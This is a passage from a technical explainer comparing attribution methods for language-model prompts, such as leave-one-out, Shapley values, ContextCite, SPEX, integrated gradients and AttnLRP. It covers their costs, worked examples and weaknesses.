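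3. Measure how far apart the two samples are with the energy distance,

$$E = 2\,\bar d(Y, Y') - \bar d(Y, Y) - \bar d(Y', Y'),$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance between a completion from one set and a completion from the other.

4. Compute a p-value with a permutation test.
5. Average the distances and p-values over the neighbors. If a word appears more than once, average over its positions too.

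Suppose the distance between two answers is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are identical. If the original prompt always gives "trees" and the edited one always gives "aluminum", $E$ is 2. If both prompts give each answer half the time, $E$ is $2(0.5) - 0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, even though individual answers often differ.

The paper illustrates the method with two requests for legal advice. In one, the model's answers depend most on the alleged crime, as they should. In the other, they are sensitive to the person's name, which should not affect the advice. Replacing the name suits this problem better than deleting it, because the sentence stays intact. The paper treats the result as a reason to investigate further, and a tester would still need to check whether the change in the advice matters.

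A second example is a software contract, where "agreement" and "California" scored high and "product" scored low. In a third, about a patient with breathing problems, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. The paper presents this as confirmation that the model is stable, but a non-significant result can't establish that.

The size of a swap can also distort the scores. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* defines sensitivity as the change in the output divided by the size of the edit, but its algorithm leaves out the division. A word with no close synonyms can therefore score higher just because its replacements are further from the original.

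The last step is statistically flawed because an average of p-values isn't necessarily a valid p-value. According to *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012), doubling the average makes it valid, and no smaller multiplier works in general. Suppose three neighbors have p-values of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.09. Their average is 0.037, which looks significant at the 5% level, but doubling it gives a valid p-value of 0.074, which isn't significant.

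Averaging can also hide a strong effect. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.40 and 0.50, the doubled average is 0.60. To test whether *any* of the three swaps changed the answers, a tester can instead multiply the smallest p-value by three (the Bonferroni correction again), which gives 0.003. The tester can then check whether the neighbor with the smallest p-value changed the meaning of the prompt.

### What each method costs

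The table compares the cost of scoring a prompt with 40 different tokens.

| Method | What the model has to do | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Likelihood evaluations | 41 |
| PIZZA, one token at a time, comparing meanings | Completions | 41 |
| Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, three neighbors and 20 samples | Completions | 2,420 |
| Probabilistic attribution, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens | Likelihood evaluations | About 2 million |

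Leave-one-out needs one evaluation of the full prompt and one for each deletion. Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis needs $40 \times 3 \times 20 = 2{,}400$ completions of edited prompts, plus 20 completions of the original prompt if the tester reuses them for every comparison. The published algorithm samples new original completions for each neighbor, which would bring the total to 4,800. Reusing one set takes less compute, but an unrepresentative set would then affect every score.

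A completion also takes more work than a likelihood evaluation, because the model must generate its tokens one after another. The experiments with Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis allowed up to 256 tokens per completion, so 2,420 completions could require generating about 620,000 tokens.

Probabilistic attribution needs a likelihood evaluation for every vocabulary token at every position. Shilpika and colleagues suggest including only the most probable replacements, but leave this for future work.

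Leave-one-out is the obvious place to start for someone who has the model's weights. The sampling method makes more sense for a closed model that returns only text, especially if the tester suspects a few words and doesn't need to score all 40.

### Making leave-one-out faster

Even leave-one-out takes a lot of compute for long prompts, because the number of evaluations and the compute for each one both grow with length. AttriBoT reduces the compute with four techniques. Liu and colleagues tested them on questions about supplied documents, scoring sentences or paragraphs rather than single tokens.

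Deleting a sentence doesn't affect the model's calculations for the text before it, so the software can cache and reuse those calculations. On average, about half the text comes before the deletion, so caching should make the process twice as fast. The measured speedup was 1.6 times.

In **hierarchical scoring**, the software scores whole paragraphs first, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and then scores their sentences. If a prompt has ten paragraphs of five sentences each and the software keeps two paragraphs, it makes ten deletions from the full text and ten from a much shorter one, instead of 50 from the full text. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between the two was 0.97.

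The large model writes the completion, and a smaller model from the same family scores it. When the large model was Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation with its own scores was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion.

In pruning, the smaller model removes low-scoring text, and the large model scores what remains. When the 8-billion-parameter model kept only ten pieces of text, they included 85% of the pieces that the large model scored exceptionally high.

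Combining these techniques made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster. Scoring a completion then took about a thirtieth of the time it took to generate. At a 300-fold speedup, the scores were only 10% less accurate at picking out sentences that human annotators had marked as important.

These results may not carry over to single tokens. Usually only a few sentences in a document contain the answer, so a small model can find them fairly easily. Tokens depend more on their neighbors than sentences do, as in "not guilty", so a phrase's score may be far from the sum of its tokens' scores.

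The results also don't show that a small model can stand in for a large one from a different family. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* compared word rankings from seven models, and the highest rank correlation between any two was 0.44. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since the correlation between those two fluctuated when the samples were small, but the low correlations are a reason to be cautious about scoring a closed model's completions with an unrelated open model.

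Liaw and colleagues use a method in which the number of model runs depends on the accuracy required but not on the length of the prompt. They give each token a masking level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked). Their algorithm measures how the output responds to small changes in these levels, including random combinations of changes, and extrapolates to the effect of fully masking a single token. It needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ runs to estimate every score to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs.

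The guarantee holds only if the output responds smoothly enough to the dials, a condition Liaw and colleagues call stability. They tested for it on Llama-3.2-1B with a single prompt containing 12 short passages, one of which gave the answer. They scored that passage exactly and estimated the other 11, and the results were consistent with stability. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that, with only 12 passages, computing every score directly may be faster.

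## How is credit shared when tokens work together?

Leave-one-out can give an important word a low score if another word supplies much of the same information. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *XPrompt*, give the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If a tester deletes either "doctor" or "patient", the model can still guess from the other word that the story is medical. They point out that "his" could then get the highest score.

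The opposite problem arises with phrases whose meaning depends on every word. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. The table gives invented output scores for both pairs of words, relative to the score when the prompt contains neither word in the pair. The rest of the prompt stays the same.

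| Words kept | "doctor" and "patient" | "green" and "hand" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First word only | 4 | 0 |
| Second word only | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

Leave-one-out compares the last row with the two rows above it. It credits "doctor" and "patient" with 1 each, although together they add 5. It credits "green" and "hand" with 5 each, and the total of 10 is twice the effect of the phrase.

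### Shapley values and interactions

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's gains among its members. Applied to a prompt, the method adds the words one at a time in every possible order, records how much each word raises the score when added, and averages the results for each word. "Doctor" raises the score by 4 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. "Green" raises it by 0 if it comes first and by 5 if second, so its value is also 2.5. In both examples, the values of the two words add up to 5, the effect of the pair.

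Let $N$ be the set of $n$ words that the tester can remove, and let $v(S)$ be the score when the tester keeps only the words in $S$. In the form that Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, use, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \; \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\} \\ |S| = k-1}} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}.$$

The inner sum is the word's average gain when exactly $k-1$ other words are already present. The outer sum averages over $k$.

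Shapley values can't distinguish the two examples, because all four words get 2.5. The difference appears in the interaction, the part of the score that neither word produces alone. For two words it is

$$I_{\{1,2\}} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

This is $5 - 4 - 4 + 0 = -3$ for "doctor" and "patient", which overlap, and $5 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 5$ for "green" and "hand", which need each other. For a set $S$ of any size, the formula is

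$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |S'|} \, v(S').$$

Adding $v(\varnothing)$ to all the interactions among the kept words gives back the score $v$. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values are therefore two ways of dividing the same interactions:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) = \sum_{S \ni i} I_S, \qquad \phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I_S}{|S|}.$$

Leave-one-out gives each word the full amount of every interaction it belongs to, so "doctor" gets $4 - 3 = 1$. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members, so "doctor" gets $4 - 3/2 = 2.5$.

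Equal splitting can make an influential word look irrelevant. Suppose a sentiment score is 3 for "happy", −3 for "unhappy", −3 for "not happy" and 3 for "not unhappy". In "not unhappy", "not" and "un" each lower the score by 6 if added first and raise it by 6 if added second. These changes average to a Shapley value of 0 for each, although deleting either one reverses the sentiment. Leave-one-out gives each a value of 6, so it is more informative here.

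### Why exact values need $2^n$ prompts

A tester can keep or remove each of $n$ words, so a prompt has $2^n$ versions, which is about a million for 20 words and about 1.1 trillion for 40. The Shapley formula gives every version some weight, and the full list of interactions also uses them all, so the tester can't skip any without further assumptions about the model.

Exact calculation is therefore practical only for short texts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* applies it to multiple-choice questions such as "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs", whose nine words and four one-word options have 8,192 versions. The largest 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced the models' scores on all versions with little error.

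That result suggests finding the few interactions that matter and ignoring the rest, but even a small share can include many interactions. The paper counts two kinds of interaction for each set of words, so 3% would be about 490 for a 13-word question. The paper also argues that interactions reveal the model's internal logic because together they match its output exactly. That match is an algebraic identity that holds for any function, so it is not evidence about the model. The finding that a small share is enough is evidence, but only about how the output responds to masking.

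### Sampling instead of listing

A tester can estimate Shapley values by averaging each word's gain over random orders of the words instead of trying every order. The gain from "doctor" is 4 or 1 with equal probability, so its average over 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.15. For 40 words, 100 orders take about 3,900 versions of the prompt. The tester doesn't have to assume that interactions are few or small, but needs more orders when a word's gain varies widely.

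Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, sample sets of tokens instead of orders. Their method needs only the model's text:

1. Generate a completion from the full prompt.
2. Generate one completion with each token deleted alone, and more from a random sample of other subsets.
3. Measure how similar each completion is to the original one, using weighted word counts.
4. For each token, take the average similarity of the completions whose prompts contained it, and subtract the average for those whose prompts didn't.

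Step 4 produces Banzhaf values rather than Shapley values, even if the sample includes every subset. It weights all subsets equally, while the Shapley formula gives equal total weight to each subset *size*. The two values agree for a pair of words but not for larger groups. If three words add 6 only when all are present, each has a Shapley value of 2 and a Banzhaf value of 1.5, so the Banzhaf values add up to 4.5 instead of the full 6.

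The size of the sample matters more. If it contains only the single deletions, step 4 ranks the tokens in the same order as leave-one-out and again undervalues "doctor" and "patient". Horovicz and Goldshmidt found that random subsets clearly improved accuracy only when the sample included at least 40% of all subsets. For a 20-token prompt, that is about 420,000 completions.

They also inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these scored lower than the real words. The average gap was 0.033 with TokenSHAP and 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words. Random scores should produce no gap on average, but here they produced one of 0.017, so the 0.033 gap is weak evidence that TokenSHAP can distinguish inserted words from real ones.

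TokenShapley, by Xiao and colleagues, avoids sampling by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. The predictor stores an embedding of the text just before each token in a supplied document. To explain a token in the completion, it embeds the question and the completion so far, finds the closest stored embedding, and guesses the token that came next in the document. The score $v(S)$ is 1 if the predictor guesses correctly using only the document tokens in $S$, and 0 if not. Only the closest matches can affect the guess, so the exact Shapley values are quick to calculate.

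On QuoteSum, a set of questions with passages that contain the answers, TokenShapley picked the right passage for 91% to 93% of the marked answer words. Another method, which compares the model's internal representations, scored 76% to 84% when Xiao and colleagues ran it. But its developers had reported 89% to 90% for two of the three models, which would reduce TokenShapley's lead on them to about two points.

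These are exact Shapley values for the simple predictor, so they are useful only if the language model depends on the same tokens. A document token can receive positive credit only if it is identical to the completion token. In "Please translate 'cat' into French", neither "cat" nor "French" could receive positive credit for "chat". The method therefore works better for names or numbers that the model copied from a document than for instructions.

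### Fitting a sparse linear model

ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, assumes that only a few parts of a text matter and that their effects roughly add up. It usually scores sentences:

1. Delete a random set of sentences, giving each a 50% chance of staying, and compute the probability $p$ of the original completion. Repeat this at least 32 times.
2. Convert each probability to log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Probabilities can't go above 1, so effects on them can't keep adding up, but log-odds have no limit.
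3. Fit a linear model, $\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i m_i$, where $m_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stayed and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's attribution score.

The fitting method, LASSO, adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |w_i|$, which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. It can therefore work with fewer deletions than there are sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would have needed 98. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

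Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models by removing the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the completion's log-probability fell. With 32 deletions, ContextCite did about as well as leave-one-out or better. Leave-one-out by definition finds the single sentence whose removal lowers the log-probability most, so ContextCite can only do better when several sentences are removed. When the text contained a hidden malicious instruction, ContextCite gave that instruction the highest score more than 95% of the time.

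We can see what the additive assumption does by fitting a linear model, without the penalty, to the two word pairs:

| Words kept | "doctor" and "patient", actual | Linear fit | "green" and "hand", actual | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | −1.25 |
| One | 4 | 3.25 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Both | 5 | 5.75 | 5 | 3.75 |

All four words get a weight of 2.5, so random deletions correct leave-one-out's mistake with "doctor" even though the fitted model is additive. The fit is better for the first pair, where $R^2$, the share of the variance in the scores that the fit predicts, is 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the second.

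Each member's weight shrinks as the group gets larger. Suppose five sentences state the same fact, and any one of them is enough to raise the score by 5. A sentence then makes a difference only when the other four are missing, which happens in 1 of 16 random deletions. Its weight is about $5/16 = 0.31$, and the LASSO penalty may reduce that to zero. The weight is the same if the answer requires all five sentences, because each one then matters only when the other four are present. The Shapley value is 1 per sentence in both cases.

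### Searching for the most influential set

Chang and colleagues look for the group of $k$ tokens whose joint removal does the most damage. If $x_{\setminus S}$ is the prompt with the tokens in $S$ masked, the task is

$$\max_{|S| = k} \; \big[\, p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{\setminus S}) \,\big].$$

A 40-token prompt has 9,880 possible groups of three, so they use a guided search instead of trying them all:

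1. Calculate the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a slight masking of each token.
2. Mask the $k$ tokens with the largest gradients.
3. Pick one masked and one unmasked token at random, favoring large gradients, and swap them.
4. Keep the swap if it makes the original completion less likely. Otherwise undo it, and repeat from step 3.

The table shows the completion's probability after masking three tokens, divided by its original probability. A lower ratio means the method found more influential tokens. Each row covers about 110 prompts.

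| Model and prompts | Random tokens | Leave-one-out | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, instructions | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Llama 2, news | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2, counseling | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna, instructions | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Vicuna, news | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Vicuna, counseling | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The joint search found tokens that were more influential than those found by leave-one-out in every row, but the difference was small except for Llama 2 on news, where it was large.

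Chang and colleagues report that the search took about 15 seconds per prompt, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for leave-one-out. Most of that gap is probably because their leave-one-out software processed the completion one token at a time. The single-pass scoring described earlier would be much faster.

The search requires the model's weights, and the tester has to choose $k$ in advance. With $k = 1$, it misses the same tokens as leave-one-out. With $k = 2$, it can find "doctor" and "patient", but it may miss half of an idiom. Deleting "green" already removes the full effect of "green hand", so deleting "hand" as well has no further effect. Pairing "green" with any unrelated word that has even a small effect of its own would score higher than pairing it with "hand".

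### Recovering the interactions themselves

SPEX, from Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, looks for the few large interactions in a long prompt without listing all the possible ones. It first writes the score in a different form:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T).$$

We add each term $F(T)$ if the tester keeps an even number of the words in $T$, and subtract it if the number is odd. For "doctor" and "patient", the constant term is 3.25, each single-word term is −1.25 and the pair's term is −0.75. When the tester keeps both words, we subtract the single-word terms and add the other two, so the total is $3.25 + 1.25 + 1.25 - 0.75 = 5$. Multiplying the pair's term by 4 gives the interaction, −3.

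This form is less sensitive to noise than the interaction formula. An interaction among ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, so independent errors in those scores produce an error 32 times as large in the result. Each $F(T)$ is an average over all the scores, so small errors in them cause only a small error in $F(T)$.

The algorithm uses ideas from error-correcting codes, which recover messages sent over noisy channels:

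1. Run the model on 256 versions of the prompt, chosen so that the terms fall into 256 groups and the results reveal each group's total. If few terms are large, most groups contain at most one large term.
2. Switch a chosen set of words from kept to masked, or the reverse, in all 256 versions, and run them again. A term changes sign if the set includes an odd number of its words. After many such switches, the pattern of sign changes identifies the words in the term.
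3. Estimate the size of each identified term and subtract it from the totals, which may reveal others. Repeat until no more appear.

SPEX does this with three different groupings. For a prompt with 37 to 92 removable words, each grouping needs 36 sets of 256 runs, for a total of $3 \times 256 \times 36 = 27{,}648$ runs. The total grows slowly with prompt length, to 43,008 runs for 1,000 words.

Kang and colleagues tested how well each method predicted the model's score on 10,000 new random maskings of each text. The table gives the average $R^2$. The linear method, LIME, resembles ContextCite but gives more weight to lightly edited prompts. HotpotQA questions require facts from several sentences, and DROP questions require counting or arithmetic.

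| Text | Linear method | All single words and pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.62 | too many pairs | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | too many pairs | 0.63 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.43 | too many pairs | 0.48 |

The largest gain is on short HotpotQA texts, where combining sentences matters most. The gain is smaller on long texts, and on DROP even SPEX leaves about half the variance unexplained. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a linear model worked well on HotpotQA, but they used rank correlation, which doesn't measure the size of the effects.

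Estimated Shapley values did much worse, with an $R^2$ of −6.77 on the longer film reviews, which is worse than predicting the average every time. This doesn't make them wrong, because Shapley values are defined to divide up the difference in output between the full prompt and the empty one, and that doesn't guarantee good predictions when half the words are missing.

Interactions can show which words influence a model together, as in a test of GPT-4o mini. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem, a well-known moral dilemma, so that the trolley was heading *away* from the people on the track. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92% of the time. Shapley values showed that the two occurrences of "trolley" did the most to push it toward the wrong answer. SPEX found that both occurrences interacted harmfully with "pulling" and "lever". This fits the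 suggestion that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle, though the interaction alone can't prove it.

SPEX can fail if many interactions matter, because several large terms then get grouped together and the algorithm can't separate them. It also takes a lot of computation, which *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces by further assuming that when a group of words has a large term, smaller groups within it usually do too. In film reviews and image captions, removing one word from an important group left another important group more than 80% of the time.

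ProxySPEX runs the model on random maskings and fits a series of decision trees to the scores, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It then calculates the terms $F(T)$ from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough in two of the tests. ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the model runs, but its total time was between a third and a fifth of SPEX's, partly because fitting the trees also takes time.

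A decision tree chooses one word at a time, so it has trouble when words matter only in combination. In the "not unhappy" example, neither "not" nor "un" changes the score on average, so choosing either one first doesn't improve the tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with simulated scores that depended on groups of five words but not on any smaller group.

### Choosing a method

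The table compares the number of model runs for a prompt with 40 removable words.

| Method | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values or interactions | About 1.1 trillion |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | About 3,900 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 in the published tests |
| Joint search | One gradient calculation, plus one run per swap |
| SPEX | 27,648 |
| ProxySPEX | About 430 to 1,700 |

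ContextCite is a sensible first choice for a long document because it takes little compute and usually only a few sentences matter. If its linear model predicts the effects of new random deletions poorly, interactions are a likely cause, and ProxySPEX is the less compute-intensive way to look for them.

A tester who already suspects that two particular words interact can calculate the interaction without any of these algorithms, by scoring four versions of the prompt (with both words, with each one alone and with neither) and keeping the rest of the prompt the same. If the scores come from sampled completions, the tester should run each version several times, because the interaction combines four noisy scores and its standard error is twice that of a single score.

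## What do gradients add when the model's weights are available?

Most methods so far edit the prompt and run the model again, so they need more computation as the number of edits grows. A tester who has the model's weights can instead calculate how a tiny change to each token would affect the output, for all tokens at once.

This is possible because a model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that often has thousands of entries. A tester can only delete a token or keep it, but can change the numbers in its embedding by any amount. Let $F$ be an output score, such as the log-probability of the completion, and let $x_t$ be the embedding of token $t$. The gradient $g_t = \partial F / \partial x_t$ lists how fast $F$ changes as each number in $x_t$ changes. For a small change $\delta$,

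$$F(x_t + \delta) \approx F(x_t) + g_t \cdot \delta.$$

To calculate the gradient, the software runs the model once, stores the intermediate results, and then works backward from the score. It calculates how the score responds to the last layer's values, then uses the chain rule to do the same for each earlier layer, back to the embeddings. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the tokens, so a 40-token prompt needs one forward and one backward pass, while leave-one-out needs 41 evaluations. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed one example at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass.

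Two common methods turn a token's gradient into a single score. The length of the gradient, $\lVert g_t \rVert$, measures the largest effect that a small change of fixed size to the embedding could have. It is never negative, so it can't show whether the token supports the completion or works against it. Gradient times input, $g_t \cdot x_t$, can be negative, and it estimates how much the completion's score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. For an embedding of $(2, -1)$ and a gradient of $(0.5, 0.3)$, the length is 0.58 and gradient times input is $1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7$.

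### When the gradient is zero but the input matters

The estimate can be badly wrong if the score levels off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example that simplifies to $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$. The function rises steadily until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though reducing $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

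Language models have flat regions too. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.999, a small increase in the answer's raw score (the number the model converts into a probability) raises the log-probability by only a thousandth as much. A word that fully determines the answer can therefore have a gradient close to zero. Taking the gradient of the raw score instead avoids this at the last step, but earlier layers can also have flat regions.

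Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up gradients along a path instead of using only the one at the end. The path is a straight line from a baseline $x'$, which stands for missing input, to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. The attribution is therefore $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is the full effect of the input.

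The result illustrates a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

A token's score is the sum of the attributions of all the numbers in its embedding, so the token scores have the same total as the individual attributions. Completeness requires the output to change continuously along the path, which may not hold in mixture-of-experts models because they switch between subnetworks.

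The software replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. With five points in the example ($x$ = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the attribution is 0.8 instead of 1. Completeness makes this error easy to detect, because the attributions no longer add up to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of that change, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Integrated gradients can therefore take more compute than leave-one-out on a short prompt.

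Integrated gradients also differs from a plain gradient when one word's effect depends on another. Let $a$ and $b$ measure, from 0 to 1, how fully "doctor" and "patient" are present. The formula $4a + 4b - 3ab$ reproduces the four scores from the earlier example. With both words present, the gradient for each is $4 - 3 = 1$, the same as leave-one-out. Along the straight path from neither word to both, $a = b = \alpha$ and the gradient for each word is $4 - 3\alpha$, which averages 2.5, the Shapley value. For "green" and "hand", the formula is $5ab$, so the gradient for each word is 5 when both are present, while integrated gradients again gives 2.5.

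These matches depend on how the score behaves when a word is only partly present. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a zero baseline and inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Both divisions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider choosing between them somewhat subjective.

### Relevance propagation

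Gradients can be noisy in models with many layers. Relevance propagation also works backward from the output, but it replaces the chain rule with rules for dividing up the output score. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, adapted it to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their method treats the raw score of the predicted token as a quantity of "relevance" and divides it among the values in each earlier layer until it reaches the prompt tokens:

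- When a value is a sum, each part receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If a value of 4 is the sum of 3 and 1 and has a relevance of 8, the two parts receive 6 and 2.
- When a value is a product of two others, each factor receives half.
- When an operation has one input and one output, the relevance passes through unchanged.

These rules preserve the total, apart from any relevance that goes to the model's constant terms. This is called conservation and resembles completeness. The softmax step in attention is an exception. It turns raw scores $z_i$ into shares $s_i$ that add up to 1, and the rule is

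$$R(z_i) = z_i \Big( R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j) \Big).$$

If every $z_i$ is zero, no relevance passes back, even though the shares are equal and above zero. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) attributes the missing relevance to a constant built into the softmax. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing versions of LRP also ignore the signals that mark each token's position.

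Achtibat and colleagues tested several methods for scoring tokens on a LLaMA 2 model with 7 billion parameters. For each method, they replaced tokens with a neutral value in two orders, from highest score to lowest and from lowest to highest, and compared how the output fell. A higher number in the table means the method separated important tokens from unimportant ones more clearly.

| Method | Classifying film reviews | Predicting the next word on Wikipedia |
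|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP, an earlier form of relevance propagation | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP did best on both tasks, and gradient times input was barely better than chance.

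A weakness of relevance propagation is that its scores can depend on how the calculation is programmed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ as an example. If the program computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the equal-split rule scores the three numbers 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each number a score of 8 in both cases.

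You et al. then built two small image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders. The correlation between the two classifiers' AttnLRP scores should have been 1 but was 0.79. The classifiers used simplified attention without the softmax. In a standard transformer, the softmax prevents this reordering, so the experiment doesn't show how large the problem is in ordinary language models.

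The same paper compared several methods with leave-one-out on BERT, an older model that classifies text. On sentences from film reviews, the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. A method with a low correlation can still identify important tokens well. When You and colleagues removed many tokens in order of score, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better than leave-one-out (0.83 to 0.78). On full reviews, its lead was much larger (6.36 to 3.14). One likely reason is that leave-one-out scores only single deletions.

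*From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP to study prompts that ask a model to write optimization algorithms. The example code in the prompt and the instructions attached to it had the strongest influence on the new code. The researchers therefore put established algorithms into the prompts, and their simple search achieved the best average rank in five of six comparisons with other methods. This shows that better examples help, which is consistent with the AttnLRP results, but it doesn't test the scores of individual tokens.

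### Why attention weights are a poor substitute

When a model processes a token, each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. These attention weights look like attribution scores, and anyone with the model's parameters can read them without a backward pass.

An attention weight shows only how much of a token's information a unit takes in, not what that information is or what the model does with it. A token can have a weight of 0.9 and almost no effect if the numbers it passes on are close to zero. Attention weights also leave out the layers between attention steps, where models store much of their factual knowledge. And they are the same whichever output the tester wants to explain, so they can't separate the reasons for "trees" from the reasons for "aluminum".

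Attention rollout multiplies attention weights together across layers, which is meant to improve on using single weights. In the LLaMA 2 tests above, it did worse than random scores on both tasks. Achtibat and colleagues also checked how often each method's top-scoring token was part of the correct answer in a question-answering test. For rollout, it was 5% of the time on one model and 2% on another, compared with 3% for random scores and at least 94% for AttnLRP.

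Rollout did better than integrated gradients in the deletion tests on BERT, so it isn't always the worst option. The table above shows that weighting attention by gradients makes it far more useful, probably because the gradients add information about which output the tester is explaining.

### Three scores from Jacobian Scopes

A gradient needs a single number to explain, usually the score of one token. Jacobian Scopes offers a choice of three. A model's last layer produces a list of numbers $y$, and the model gets each vocabulary token's raw score by multiplying $y$ by that token's own list of weights $w$. The influence of prompt token $t$ is

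$$\text{Influence}_t = \left\lVert v^{\mathsf T} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert,$$

where the direction $v$ determines which property of the output the score measures.

| Score | Direction $v$ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | The weights $w$ of a chosen token | Influence on that token's raw score |
| Fisher Scope | The direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the probabilities most | Influence on the whole distribution |
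| Temperature Scope | $y$ itself, scaled to length 1 | Influence on how concentrated the distribution is |

Semantic Scope is the length of the ordinary gradient. In one example, a small Llama model's prediction that a person was "liberal" depended most on the word "Columbia", while its prediction of "conservative" depended on "the South".

For Fisher Scope, it might seem simpler to take the gradient of the distance between the old and new distributions. But that distance is zero when nothing has changed, which is its minimum, so its gradient is zero for every token. Fisher Scope uses the curvature at that point instead. If $p$ is the list of probabilities and $W$ contains the weights of every vocabulary token, the curvature is

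$$W^{\mathsf T} \big( \operatorname{diag}(p) - p p^{\mathsf T} \big) W,$$

and $v$ is the direction in which it is largest.

If "trees" and "aluminum" were the only possible answers, this direction would be $w_{\text{trees}} - w_{\text{aluminum}}$. Fisher Scope would then measure how strongly each prompt token affects the relative probability of the two answers. Semantic Scope for "trees" could also rank a token highly for raising both answers' raw scores equally, which leaves their probabilities unchanged.

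Temperature Scope works because lengthening the vector $y$ multiplies every raw score by the same factor, which concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues recommend it for tasks such as continuing a series of numbers, where a tester may want to know what makes the model confident.

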